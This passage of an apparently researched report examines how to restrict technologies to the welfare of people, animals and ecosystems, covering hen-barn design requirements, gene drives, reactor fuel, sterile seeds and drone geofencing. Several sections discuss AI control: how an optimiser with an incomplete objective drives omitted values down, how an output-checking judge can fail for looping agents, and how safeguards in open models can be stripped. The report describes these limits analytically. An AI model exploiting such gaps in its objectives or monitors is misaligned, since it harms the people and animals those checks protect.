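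Putting animals first also favours extinction, unless the welfare of flies counts. Jonathan Birch's list of sentience candidates includes all adult insects, so a regulator who follows him cannot ignore flies. Extinction would prevent vast numbers of flies from ever living, while the barrier requires people to breed and release flies indefinitely. At 300 million a week, the Texas factory alone would release 15.6 billion a year. Nobody knows whether a fly's life is good or bad for the fly, if it is either. Even if someone did, the two options would still lead to different numbers of flies, and probably of deer, so Arrhenius's theorems apply and no complete ranking of the outcomes will satisfy every intuition.

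The *Science* paper's treatment of *Anopheles gambiae* mosquitoes helps show what rule it follows. These mosquitoes spread malaria, which kills more than half a million people a year, so the argument for eliminating them is arguably stronger than the argument for eliminating screwworms. Yet the paper finds no need for their extinction, because eliminating malaria requires eradicating only the parasite they carry. Bed nets, vaccines, health care and temporary suppression of the mosquitoes could achieve that. Screwworm has no similar alternative, because the fly is itself the parasite.

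The other case concerns rats and mice that threaten rare birds on islands. A gene drive could remove them more humanely than poison, with a very slight risk that it would escape and wipe out the species worldwide. Kaebnick and colleagues would not accept local eradication if the risk of global extinction were more than negligible, and they know of no commentator who would. They are evidently not adding up species with equal weights, because a small chance of losing one rat species would then seem acceptable for the sake of saving many bird species. Their position is closer to a rule that protects every species from extinction, with an exception when the harm is extreme, the ecological risk is low and nothing less will work. They may hold it partly because researchers are developing drives that are limited to one place or a short time, which makes the risk unnecessary.

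An exception of this kind is hard to write into law, because people will disagree about what is extreme. It should also cover older technology. A plan published by the International Atomic Energy Agency would clear the screwworm from South America with sterile insects that are not genetically modified. If it worked, it would also make the screwworm extinct, but a rule limited to gene technology would not apply to it.

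Kaebnick and colleagues would leave the trade-offs to collective decisions. For most releases of modified organisms, they give priority to local people, with a primary role for Indigenous peoples, and do not want voices from richer countries to dominate. This approach works for clearing screwworm from one region, where the people who live with the fly know most about it and bear most of the consequences. Extinction also removes the fly for everyone else, and people far from a species' range have long claimed a stake in its survival. Uruguay, where South American interest in eradication began, could reasonably decide to rid its own cattle of screwworm, but its voters would have a weaker claim to decide whether the species should exist.

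## Turning the welfare standard into design requirements

Even after a regulator chooses floors as the rule for conflicts between people, animals and ecosystems, an engineer doesn't know how many nests to put in a hen barn, or how soon a backup fan must start after a power cut. Design methods are meant to turn values into specific requirements like these. The best known is value sensitive design, which the researcher Batya Friedman and her colleagues first developed for computer systems.

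### Value sensitive design

*The Ecological Turn in Design* (Umbrello, 2021) describes the method's three investigations. In the conceptual investigation, designers work out whom the technology will affect and which values are at stake. Direct stakeholders use the technology, while indirect stakeholders are affected by it without using it. For an automated egg barn, the farmer is a direct stakeholder and a neighbour who smells the manure is an indirect one. In the empirical investigation, designers interview, survey or observe these people to learn what they care about. In the technical investigation, they study how the technology's mechanisms help or hinder those values.

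Designers repeat the investigations and use the findings of each to revise the others. They might begin with the farmer's autonomy as a value, then learn from interviews that farmers want to silence alarms at night. The technical work could show that a silenced alarm leaves a failed fan undiscovered until morning. The designers would then have to reconsider whether autonomy includes silencing alarms at night.

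Friedman's list of relevant values includes human welfare, privacy, autonomy, informed consent, accountability, calmness and environmental sustainability, but omits animal welfare. Sustainability here means keeping ecosystems able to meet people's needs now and in future. A designer who follows the list would therefore protect a marsh because it supplies people with clean water, but would have no reason to consider the welfare of hens unless a person cares about them.

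### From a value to a requirement

In *Design for values*, Van de Poel (2024) distinguishes two tasks that designers often treat as one. Conceptualising a value means clarifying what it is, largely independently of any product. Specifying it means translating it into norms and requirements for a specific product and setting.

His example is privacy in a health app. If privacy means secrecy, the app should collect as little data as possible and delete it after some time. If it means control over one's data, the app must record what each user has agreed to share and let them change it. If it means that data goes only where people find it appropriate, for instance to their doctor but not their employer, the designer must first find out what people expect and then design the app to match. Designers also need to work out what hen welfare means, because the rival theories of welfare can lead to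 different barn designs.

Van de Poel proposes a values hierarchy with values at the top, norms in the middle and design requirements at the bottom. He used hen housing as an example in a 2018 lecture, which the Delft Design for Values Institute's *From Vague Social / Ethical Values to Concrete Design Requirements* (2018) summarises. The value is animal welfare, and the norms include that a hen should have enough living space and that she should have a laying nest. The space norm becomes a requirement of at least 450 square centimetres of floor per hen, with a height of 40 centimetres over at least 65 per cent of the area.

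Those are dimensions for a battery cage. For cage-free barns, a 1999 European Union directive allows at most nine hens per square metre of usable area, or about 1,111 square centimetres each. The barn hen gets about two and a half times the space, even though the value and the norm are the same in both cases. Nobody can deduce the number from the word "enough", so whoever picks it is making a further judgement about welfare.

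The table turns hen welfare into design requirements for an automated barn with 20,000 hens. The space and nest figures follow the directive, and the others are illustrative.

| Norm | Design requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Hens have room to move | At least 2,223 m² of usable floor | Measure the floor |
| Hens can nest | One nest per 7 hens, so 2,858 nests | Count the nests and film whether hens use them |
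| The air does not sting | Ammonia below 20 parts per million at head height | Take readings across the barn in winter |
| Staff find sick hens early | Cameras flag 90 per cent of sick hens within a day | Have a vet examine a sample of hens |
| A breakdown does not harm hens | Backup fans start within 5 minutes | Cut the power |

The camera requirement doesn't limit false alarms. Suppose 1 per cent of the hens, or 200, are sick. Cameras that meet the requirement flag 180 of them. If they also wrongly flag 1 per cent of the 19,800 healthy hens, they raise 198 false alarms, and more than half of all alarms are wrong. A farmer who finds a few healthy birds every morning may stop checking. The designer needs to add a limit on false alarms and run a trial to see how farmers respond to true ones. Van de Poel recommends testing prototypes in unintended as well as intended uses.

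A barn could pass every test in the table and still be bad for hens, perhaps because the nests are too bright or because the birds injure each other for a reason nobody foresaw. The designer could add a requirement about the outcome, such as a limit of 1,740 hours of hurtful pain per hen, the Welfare Footprint Institute's estimate for aviaries. Such a requirement is closer to the welfare standard itself, but nobody can check it until a flock has lived in the barn. An approval body would probably want requirements on features before release and on outcomes afterwards.

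An inspector can also use a hierarchy from the bottom up, by asking what a feature is for. Suppose the software dims the lights. If this is done because hens peck each other less in dim light, the requirement serves animal welfare. If the purpose is to save feed, because calm hens eat less, the requirement serves to cut the owner's costs, and the inspector has found a value that nobody wrote down.

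When requirements conflict, designers can score the options on a common scale (the weighted sum) or set a minimum for each value (the floor). Van de Poel describes two other strategies that a regulator comparing finished projects doesn't have. Designers can respecify a value by looking for another adequate way to meet it. If dust from the litter that hens bathe in harms the workers' lungs, a less dusty material may serve the hens as well. They can also invent a design that removes the conflict, such as a separate bathing area with its own air extraction. Either could be easier than deciding how much harm to workers the hens' baths justify.

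The hierarchy is little help in deciding whether to build the product at all. At the lecture, someone asked whether a designer who cares about animal welfare should refuse to design a battery cage. Van de Poel agreed that the question matters morally but said that his approach has a different starting point. A team can therefore follow every step correctly and still produce a well-specified cage. Anyone restricting a technology to welfare has to ask whether it should be built before drawing the hierarchy.

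### Who speaks for the hens

Umbrello bases the case for including animals on the method's existing category of indirect stakeholders, who count because a technology affects them, whether or not they use it. Hens, and wild birds near the barn, fit that description, although they can't take part in an interview or weigh reasons with people.

Umbrello proposes a modified version of contractualism. For the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, an act is wrong if it would be disallowed by any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject as a basis for agreement. Infants and people with severe cognitive impairments can't negotiate principles, so contractualists let a trustee represent them. Umbrello argues that being human is an arbitrary reason for allowing a trustee. If so, animals can have trustees too, and a design team should appoint specialists to represent the interests of animals and the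 wider biosphere.

Much of the article rests on posthumanism, a tradition that denies humans a privileged place among living things, and the article asks designers to discard conventional moral theories. Few engineering firms will do that, but anyone who already accepts that a hen has moral standing can use the argument about indirect stakeholders on its own.

The harder problem is that every trustee is human and must judge the interests of other species and ecosystems. A trustee for hens can at least cite tests of what hens will work to get, but there is no comparable experiment for a marsh. Even trustees for hens may disagree because they hold different theories of welfare. Faunalytics' *The Overlaps Between Artificial Intelligence & Animal Welfare* summarises work that treats finding out animals' values and combining them as separate problems. A trustee who found out what hens value would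 still have to combine those values with those of other affected animals, such as foxes or the mites that live on hens. Umbrello accepts that designing for sheep means excluding foxes.

It also matters who appoints the trustee. *Animal-centred AI* (2024) proposes that ethicists, computer scientists and animal welfare scientists work together on AI for farms, with the animal industries taking part from the design phase. Industry partners know what a farm can afford, and without them nobody might build the result. But a company that appoints the trustee would have an incentive to choose one who rarely objects.

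In value sensitive design, designers treat a feature that some stakeholders strongly oppose as a "value dam" and normally leave it out. Counting a trustee's strong objection as a value dam would give the hens something close to a veto, whereas designers can overrule a trustee who may only comment on every point. Umbrello does not propose this, and says that practical research must establish whether trustees are effective in the long term.

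### A framework of harms

A trustee needs to know what to look for, and Coghlan and Parker (2023) provide a checklist in *Harm to Nonhuman Animals from AI*, adapted from the work of the animal welfare scientist David Fraser. The egg-barn examples in the table were added for this report.

| Kind of harm | Coghlan and Parker's example | In an egg barn |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional, and illegal or condemned | Poachers hack data that conservationists use to track wildlife | An intruder shuts down the fans |
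| Intentional, but legal or accepted | Farm AI enables closer confinement | The owner adds more hens |
| Unintentional and direct | A self-driving car lacks any program to avoid small animals | A cleaning robot runs over hens |
| Unintentional and indirect | AI replaces human contact, and people neglect some of an animal's interests | Staff stop walking through the barn |
| Foregone benefits | Drug companies neglect AI for veterinary medicine because other work pays better | Nobody builds a detector for broken keels |

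Harms that are intentional but legal are the hardest for a designer to deal with, because they can occur when a product works perfectly. Precision livestock farming uses sensors and software to monitor and manage individual animals. *The shape of welfare* (2024) notes that people discuss it both as a way to meet each animal's exact needs at the right time and as a way for farms to get much larger while maintaining welfare. These aims can conflict, as an article in Nautilus explains. Software that detects disease early shortens the time that animals spend ill, but it also makes an outbreak less likely to spread unnoticed, so a farming company can crowd in more animals.

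Making the cameras more accurate would therefore not solve this problem and might make it worse. The designer needs a requirement for the whole barn. For instance, the software could be required to record the number of hens per square metre and report any density above the one at which the system passed its tests. Like many such requirements, this would cost the buyer money, so a developer may hesitate to include it unless competitors must do the same.

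Coghlan and Parker define harm as a setback to an individual animal's interests, and leave open which theory of welfare is right. Under this definition, damage to a species or an ecosystem counts as harm only insofar as it affects individual animals. A designer trying to protect humans, animals and ecosystems would therefore need a separate checklist for ecosystem condition.

In *Benefitting nonhuman animals with AI* (2023), the ethicist Leonie Bossert replied that avoiding harm is too low an aim and proposed expanding the framework to cover benefits. As Coghlan and Parker report in *Helping and not Harming Animals with AI* (2024), she worried that focusing on harm might perpetuate a reductionist view of animals, in which a good life is merely one without pain. She also pointed out that the category of foregone benefits mostly covers ways to stop harms that people already cause, such as replacing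 animals in experiments, rather than the full range of good that AI could do for animals.

Coghlan and Parker agree that "do no harm" is an inadequate account of what people owe animals and that a framework of benefits would be valuable. But they deny that their harm framework is reductionist, because they count the absence of play, company or other good things as a harm. They also give three reasons for keeping harm separate from benefit. Most technology companies do not exist to benefit animals, so they may have no strict duty to do so, but they normally have a duty not to make animals worse off. Governments increasingly regulate AI through risk assessments, and a list of harms fits easily into a risk assessment. Finally, developers already tend to exaggerate the good their products will do, and a focus on benefits could encourage them to expand AI before anyone has checked for harm.

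The first reason depends on a view of duty that many utilitarians reject, as Coghlan and Parker acknowledge. If what matters is how hens fare, failing to prevent a broken bone can be as bad as causing one. The argument about risk assessments is more practical and doesn't depend on that view of duty.

### Forbidding harm and requiring benefit

IoF2020's method guide *How do we integrate these values in our solution?* notes that the norms in a hierarchy can be prohibitions or commands. "Do not injure hens" and "improve hens' lives" express the same value, but they rule out different designs. If an existing aviary causes 1,740 hours of hurtful pain per hen, a new barn that causes 1,900 hours breaks both norms, and one that causes 1,500 meets both. A barn that causes exactly 1,740 hours satisfies the prohibition but not the command.

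A company that builds nothing also satisfies the prohibition. The command must also specify who has to act and how large an improvement is enough. If any improvement counts, a barn that saves each hen one hour of pain would pass. The choice of baseline affects both norms. Even the barn that causes 1,900 hours of pain is a large improvement over a conventional cage, which causes an estimated 4,053 hours.

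Coghlan and Parker's category of foregone benefits blurs the distinction between harming animals and failing to help them. They describe harm as making an individual worse off than it is or would otherwise be. A hen with a broken keel is worse off than she would have been if someone had built a detector, so on a broad reading every failure to help is a harm, and a prohibition on harm would oblige developers to build anything useful to animals. Coghlan and Parker avoid this conclusion by claiming only that *some* omissions may be culpable, so legislators would have to specify which ones.

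Laukkonen and colleagues apply an argument similar to Bossert's to AI systems and their users. They argue that training a system only to avoid failures allows a wide range of behaviour that is "not-unsafe" but doesn't reliably benefit anyone. They acknowledge that avoiding harm is easier to measure than providing benefit, and easier to justify to people with different values. Their safeguard against paternalism is to let users choose a system's goals. A hen can't make that choice, so a requirement to benefit animals needs more evidence that the supposed benefit is real.

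The phrase "only for welfare" seems to require that a technology both avoid harm and provide a benefit. A machine that polishes pebbles no one will look at harms nobody, but it hardly serves welfare because it helps nobody either. For most products, a designer could treat the prohibition on harm as a set of tests the product must pass and the benefit as the reason for building it.

### Optimising an incomplete objective

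Any list of requirements will leave something out, and the omission matters more when somebody optimises hard for what is on the list. Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proved a theorem about this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), using a model in which a person values several attributes of the world and a machine's objective includes only some of them.

The theorem has three main conditions. First, resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. Second, the machine's objective always rises when the attributes it includes rise, but it omits at least one that the person values. Third, the machine keeps optimising indefinitely. The omitted attributes then fall towards their lowest possible levels. The person's overall utility also falls without limit if, roughly, no achievable amount of the other attributes can make up for losing one completely.

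Suppose, for example, that people, animals and ecosystems share ten units of some resource, and the true value of a division is the sum of the square roots of the three shares, so each extra unit a group receives adds less value than the one before. The machine's objective counts only people, and the machine takes equally from the other two groups.

| People | Animals | Ecosystems | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
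| 2 | 4 | 4 | 5.41 |
| 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 5.48 |
| 6 | 2 | 2 | 5.28 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 4.83 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 3.16 |

The machine moves from (2, 4, 4) to (10, 0, 0) and registers steady progress because the people's share has risen from 2 to 10, but true value has fallen from 5.41 to 3.16. It can't fall further here because the square root of zero is zero. If true value were instead the sum of the logarithms, it would fall towards minus infinity as the animals' share approached zero, a case that meets the theorem's further condition.

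The table also shows that a machine that stops early does some good. True value rises at first, since people start with too little, and it stays above its starting point until they have about 4.8 units. A floor of 3 units for each of the other groups would stop the machine at (4, 3, 3), where true value is 5.46. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show two ways to avoid the bad result. The machine can be made to leave the attributes outside its objective as they are, or the person can revise the objective from time to time while the machine makes only limited changes between revisions.

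Each remedy requires knowledge or power that people may lack. Knowing exactly when to stop requires nearly knowing the true value. To leave an attribute unchanged, the machine must at least be able to detect it. Revision works only if the loss is reversible, and an ecosystem whose share has reached zero may not recover. So the theorem is a good argument for modest optimisation and early correction, but it doesn't prove that every incomplete objective ends in disaster.

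Real interests also don't conflict as neatly as the ten units do. A company that optimises for eggs will keep its hens alive and fed, because egg production depends on it. The theorem is most worrying for the parts of welfare that barely affect output, which might include a hen's frustration at having nowhere to nest.

### Writing the standard into AI systems

Some researchers want AI systems to learn what people value instead of following a fixed list. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed that a machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences, and that it should start out uncertain about those preferences and learn them from human behaviour. An uncertain machine has a reason to ask questions and accept correction, which makes it less likely to keep pursuing an incomplete objective. But because its objective includes only human preferences,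 it would give weight to hens only to the extent that people care about them, however much it learns.

The philosopher Adrià Moret argued in 2023 for extending this kind of project to sentient nonhumans. He started from coherent extrapolated volition, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that a very powerful AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly. Its defenders say programmers should not impose their own values on everyone else. Moret replied that, by the same reasoning, humanity's values should not be imposed on all other sentient beings, and the AI should include their volitions too. It is much harder to make sense of what a hen would want if she knew more, so here too a person, or an AI that people trained, would have to interpret her interests.

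AI developers also publish documents that describe how they want their models to behave. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models lists the interests of nonhuman beings that matter morally among the considerations for the model to weigh, but does not give them a fixed weight. OpenAI's Model Spec refers to the company's mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Neither document restricts a model to welfare, since both also include other values, such as users' freedom to make their own choices.

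European AI rules require little consideration of animals. According to Coghlan and Parker, the European Commission's draft of the AI Act considered only harms to humans, and the European Parliament added the environment. Writing shortly before the Act was adopted, they expected the required risk assessments for high-risk systems to cover the environment, but the final Article 9 refers instead to health, safety and fundamental rights. In 2025 the Commission published a code of practice to help developers of general-purpose AI comply with the Act. It lists non-human welfare and the environment among the examples of what developers should consider when identifying systemic risks. But it names only four risks that every signatory to its safety chapter must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A developer can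 therefore consider animals, decide that the risk to them is not systemic, and do nothing more.

### The ANIMA experiment

Even a developer who wants a model to care about animals has to make that value last through training. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, tested two ways of doing this on Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from Meta. They trained one copy on synthetic documents, styled as institutional reports, that linked concern for sentient beings with good results and with being a helpful AI assistant. They trained another copy by instruction-tuning, using sample questions paired with compassionate answers about animals.

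They then gave both models a test called Animal Norms In Moral Assessment (ANIMA). Its 26 questions cover topics such as farming, wildlife management and encounters with fictional species. Another AI model marks each answer pass or fail on whichever of 13 dimensions apply. One dimension is whether the answer offers less harmful alternatives that cost little more, and another is whether it avoids extending moral concern to things with no plausible basis for sentience. A model that refuses to discuss the subject scores badly.

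| Later training on unrelated material | Trained on documents | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 samples | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 samples | 52.2% | 51.7% |

After 5,000 samples, the document-trained model had lost its large initial advantage, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant. Its score had fallen by about 25 points, while the other model's had risen by 11. Brazilek and Tidmarsh were surprised that training on material unrelated to animals could raise a score for compassion towards animals, and suspect that differences in the format of the training data explain it. In a separate test, ordinary instruction-tuning raised an untrained base model's score from 10.2 per cent to between 17 and 20 per cent. ANIMA therefore seems to measure skill at answering questions as well as concern for animals.

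The initial comparison was also uneven, because the document-trained model learned from 5.12 million relevant tokens (words or parts of words) and the other model from 0.19 million. The documents may have worked better because of their form, or because there was about 27 times as much text. Running the 26 questions 30 times reduces random variation in the answers, but it doesn't make them representative of all the ways a model could affect animals. The current version of the test has 115 questions.

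Nobody has yet checked the AI judge against human experts. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the same model that wrote the training documents. When Brazilek and Tidmarsh compared documents from three models, those from Gemini led to the highest ANIMA scores, at 46.7 per cent against 38.4 and 37.3. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that Gemini may produce better training data. The judge might also give higher scores to answers that resemble its own writing. Scoring the answers with another company's model would help to distinguish these explanations.

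Both researchers belong to Compassion Aligned Machine Learning, an organisation that wants AI to show more compassion, and they thank several animal advocacy groups for their help. Their affiliation is a reason to want an independent replication, though they did publish the result that counts against their method. They still conclude that document training is more robust to later training than instruction-tuning, which is hard to reconcile with the scores in the table. Some of their other evidence is more encouraging. Documents about animals also made the model more compassionate towards people, and this effect survived some later instruction-tuning. In another experiment, further training by reinforcement learning did not reduce the scores, whereas ordinary instruction-tuning did.

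A developer could turn ANIMA into a design requirement by setting a pass mark, but the result would depend on when the model was tested. With a pass mark of 60 per cent, the document-trained model would pass at first and fail after 2,500 more training samples, although nobody had intended that training to lower its score. The requirement would therefore have to cover the finished model and every later update.

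## Choosing and building technologies that resist harmful use

A product can meet all its design requirements and its owner can still use it to do harm. A ranger's drone for counting rhinos has the same motors, battery and camera as a poacher's drone for finding them. The harm depends on what the pilot does with the pictures after landing, which nothing on board can measure. The designer could make the camera too weak to pick out a rhino, but then the ranger could not use it either.

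Designers can remove a harmful use when it needs a physical property that the good use does not. A uranium bomb needs highly enriched uranium, while most research reactors can run on less enriched uranium. When both uses need the same properties, the designer has to find a measurable sign of the harmful use, such as a drone's location, and make the product stop when it detects that sign. Such signs usually correspond only loosely to the harm. This imprecision limits designers whether or not artefacts can embody values.

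### No general test for harm

One program can examine another before anyone runs it, but this kind of check has a limit. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) proves that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program will harm people. The paper is about superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more intelligent than any person, but the proof covers programs of every kind.

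It builds on Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever. If such a procedure existed, a programmer could write a program that applies the procedure to itself and then does the opposite of what the procedure predicts.

A perfect harm checker cannot exist, because it could be used to determine whether any given program stops, and no procedure can do that for every program. For any program T, one can write a new program that runs T in isolation, so that T cannot hurt anyone, and then does something definitely harmful, such as opening a dam above a town. The new program harms people if and only if T stops, so checking it for harm would also determine whether T stops.

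The proof assumes that the programmer has already defined harm, so a complete theory of welfare would not help. The result is a case of a more general theorem, published by Henry Gordon Rice in 1953, which shows that no general test can detect a property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. "Benefits animals" is such a property, so a general test for benefit is impossible too.

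The impossibility result is about arbitrary programs, so it doesn't rule out proofs about particular ones. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Cambridge, 2021) gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes. Anyone can see what it will do. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Engineers likewise prove facts about particular programs, including software for scheduling trains. If an egg barn's controller is simple enough, the barn's developer could prove that it always signals the backup fans to start within five minutes of a power cut.

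Alfonseca and colleagues think a superintelligence could not be simple enough to predict, because it would take the state of the world as its input and be able to run any program. CSER replies that engineers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs, since the problems people want solved are not arbitrary. CSER's argument is stronger, although it concedes that a program can be predictable in principle and still too complex to predict in practice.

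The practical consequence is milder than the paper's title suggests. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that a checker's error rate could be very small, though not zero. In the 2016 version of their paper, they point out that nobody can prove a phone app won't set off a nuclear war, yet people open apps every day, confident for all practical purposes that this won't happen.

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) recommends building AI systems out of parts with proven properties instead of checking the systems afterwards. Testing every input is rarely practical, because an input of only 100 bits has 2<sup>100</sup> possible values, and a computer that tried a billion a second would need about 40 trillion years. A design that takes less computation adds a second program, called a judge, which examines each output and replaces any it rejects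 with a harmless one. As long as both programs always finish, no rejected output gets through.

The guarantee can fail when a developer runs the model in a loop as an agent that takes successive steps on its own, because the judge has examined only single steps and the agent may never finish. Melo and colleagues would limit the number of steps. They also acknowledge that the main practical difficulty is writing the judge. Context is again a problem here, since a correct answer about how much chocolate kills a dog could go to a worried owner or to a neighbour who hates the dog.

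### Reactor fuel

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction in most reactors and in uranium bombs. Uranium counts as highly enriched when that share reaches 20 per cent. Engineers designed many research reactors to run on highly enriched uranium, often about 93 per cent uranium-235, which is also excellent material for a bomb.

Governments can guard this fuel, but the US National Academies consider guarding it a temporary measure and prefer to eliminate the fuel. Since 1978 the US Department of Energy has helped operators switch to low-enriched fuel. In *111th reactor conversion advances nuclear nonproliferation and innovation in partnership with Japan* (2025), the US National Nuclear Security Administration counts 111 research reactors that have converted or shut down. In *Facts on research and implication of the conversion*, the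 operators of FRM II, a research reactor near Munich, say that over 70 have converted worldwide, which suggests that many of the 111 closed instead.

Converting a reactor to less enriched fuel somewhat reduces its performance. Fuel with a smaller share of uranium-235 has to contain more uranium in the same space, or the reactor produces fewer neutrons for research and medicine. FRM II's 2003 licence required its operators to reduce enrichment below 50 per cent by the end of 2010 if a suitable fuel was available. At the end of 2004, test plates of the most promising fuel swelled and burst. Calculations since 2022 have indicated that the reactor could run on uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent, with at most 10 per cent fewer neutrons on average across its instruments. TUM (2025), the Munich university that runs FRM II, reported that new fuel plates had survived realistic tests. However,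 the fuel has not yet qualified for use, and the reactor still runs on uranium enriched to 93 per cent.

NNSA's *Qualification of New LEU Fuels for Research Reactors* lists several other demanding reactors, in the United States, Belgium and France, that also cannot run on any approved low-enriched fuel. In June 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission was still discussing preparations for converting three American reactors, according to NRC's *Closed Meeting with DOE NNSA on HEU to LEU Conversion* (2026). Conversion has succeeded at reactors that did not really need highly enriched uranium for their useful work, but has stalled at those that nearly do.

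Low-enriched uranium fuel is a much better barrier to terrorists than to states, because enriching it further requires an enrichment plant. A government that has one can undo the restriction, which is one reason for nuclear inspections. By the standard measure of enrichment effort, uranium at 20 per cent has already had about nine-tenths of the work needed to turn natural uranium into 90 per cent material.

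Even the 20 per cent line is in dispute. Companies plan to fuel a new generation of small power reactors with uranium enriched to just below it. Union of Concerned Scientists' *Analysis Published in Science Finds High Assay Low-Enriched Uranium Fuel* (2024) reports that several physicists and engineers concluded that someone could make a weapon directly from such fuel. The American Nuclear Society published a rebuttal. NNSA (2025) responded that the risk also depends on the reactor type and the quantity and form of its fuel, and said it planned to commission a National Academies study. If the critics are right, fuel just under the line makes a bomb harder to build but not impossible. That would still be an improvement for a research reactor that now uses uranium enriched to 93 per cent, but not for a power reactor that could have used ordinary fuel at 5 per cent or less.

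### Sterile seeds

In 1998, the cotton-seed company Delta and Pine Land and the US Department of Agriculture patented a way to make a crop produce sterile seeds. The company treats the seeds with a chemical before selling them. The seeds grow normally, but the chemical activates genes that kill the embryos in the next generation. Farmers can eat or sell the harvest but cannot replant it. Lawyers and diplomats call such methods genetic use restriction technologies, and opponents call them terminator technology.

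Engineered seed sterility removes a capability, as low-enriched fuel does, but the use it removes, replanting saved seed, is not one that most people consider harmful. The Oakland Institute's *Update on the Granada Meeting* notes that millions of farmers save and reuse seed, particularly in developing countries. The obvious beneficiary is the seed company, which sells new seed every year. Farmers cannot make the dead embryos grow, although a laboratory able to engineer the crop could leave out the sterility genes.

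Sterility could also help meet a welfare standard by keeping modified genes out of wild plants. The decision reproduced in the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Genetic Use Restriction Technologies (GURTs)* mentions this possible benefit, but also asks governments to assess the risk to small populations of threatened wild relatives. Pollen from the crop might make some of their seeds sterile, and losing many seeds would endanger a rare plant.

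In 2000, the Convention's members recommended that governments approve no field tests of these seeds until scientific data justified them, and no commercial use until open assessments had covered effects on biodiversity, food security, health and society. Because this is only a recommendation, people call it a "de facto" moratorium. In March 2006, a working group rejected a proposal, supported by Australia, Canada and New Zealand, to allow field trials case by case (Ogodo and Sawahel, 2006, *Working group of the the UN Convention on Biological Diversity rejects proposal*).

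Sue Mayer of the campaign group GeneWatch UK argued that sterile seeds could look safe in a small trial and still endanger food supplies once many farmers depended on them. A representative of Monsanto, the American seed company, replied that a case-by-case assessment could include such effects. Mayer's point is stronger for field trials, because dependence on a supplier would not appear in a test plot. But a ban on trials also prevents researchers from finding out how reliably the seeds stay sterile, which a regulator would need to know. No company is known to have sold such seeds.

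In a less severe version, the seeds stay fertile but an added trait, such as pest resistance, works only if the farmer buys a chemical to switch it on. Farmers who didn't buy the chemical could still save their seed and would lose only the added trait. This protects the company's investment and restricts farmers less, but it would do nothing to stop the crop's genes from reaching wild plants.

### Gene drives that stop

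Biologists who want to use a gene drive to remove rats from one island need one that does not spread to the mainland. Charleston Noble, Kevin Esvelt and colleagues proposed such a drive in *Daisy-chain gene drives for the alteration of local populations* (2019).

The biologists split the drive into parts, each of which helps the next one spread. In a chain of three, C makes B spread, B makes A spread, and A carries the change they want. Nothing helps C spread, so half of a carrier's offspring inherit it, as with an ordinary gene. If animals that carry C have 20 per cent fewer offspring, C's frequency after ten generations is about 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or 11 per cent, of its starting value. As C disappears, B stops spreading, and then A does.

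The chain is meant to prevent permanent or worldwide spread, but it removes the main attraction of a drive, that one small release can be enough. A health ministry using a self-limiting drive against malaria mosquitoes across a continent would have to keep releasing modified mosquitoes, which a poor country might not be able to afford.

Someone who caught a released rat could not easily remove the limit. But a laboratory skilled enough to build the chain could probably build an unlimited drive, so the design protects against accidents and overreach by careful people, not against sabotage. The limit might also fail if a mutation rearranged the DNA and produced a part that spreads itself. Researchers have tested drives with separated parts in laboratory insects, but as of 2025 nobody was known to have released any type of gene drive in the wild, so it is unknown how well the limit would hold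 outside a cage.

### Drone locks

In 2013 DJI, a Chinese company and the largest maker of consumer drones, added geofencing to its drones. The drone finds its position by GPS and compares it with a map of restricted areas. It warns the pilot near a restricted area and will not fly into it (Fortune, 2015). The map covered places such as airports, prisons and government buildings.

This lock restricts where a drone can fly without changing what else it can do. Because it responds only to location, it also blocked pilots with good reasons to fly in restricted areas. The drone retailer Heliguy complained that commercial pilots could not fly near airports even after clearing the flight with air traffic control. From December 2015, registered pilots could apply to override some restrictions. The lock could not stop a pilot from harassing nesting birds on an unrestricted beach.

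DJI has since removed the locks itself, starting in Europe in January 2024. In the United States, DJI (2025) changed its no-fly zones to "enhanced warning zones" on 13 January 2025, so pilots there receive an alert and decide whether to continue. In November, DJI announced the same change for the rest of the world, and DroneDJ (2025) reported that the service for requesting overrides would close by early 2026.

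DJI explains that aviation authorities now publish their own maps and enforce their own rules, helped by Remote ID, a broadcast signal that gives a drone's identity and position. DJI also says that regulators never required the locks and that the change in Europe has not increased risk, though it is not a neutral judge of that risk. IDGA reports that Brendan Schulman, who used to run DJI's global policy, warned that the effect could be enormous, especially among pilots who know little about airspace. Commercial UAV News doubts that Remote ID can make up for the loss of the locks, because the technology has limits and many older drones probably don't comply.

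Shortly before the American change, a DJI drone weighing under 250 grams damaged the wing of an aircraft fighting wildfires in Los Angeles and temporarily put it out of service. Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* (2025) notes that pilots can switch off Remote ID on drones this light, so the FBI might have to find the pilot by other means. The collision therefore counts against relying on Remote ID. It happened before the update, so although critics of the removal cite it, it is better evidence that the locks let some flights through.

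Undoing a fuel conversion requires an enrichment plant, but DJI could undo ten years of geofencing with a software update. Safeguards in openly released AI models are weaker still, because anyone with a copy of the model can remove them. *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* (2026) suggests a middle course for research that could help weapon makers, in which developers give access only to trusted people or organisations that accept their terms. They can then withdraw access from anyone who misuses the technology. However, honest researchers without an institution behind them may be unable to get access.

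### Relinquishment

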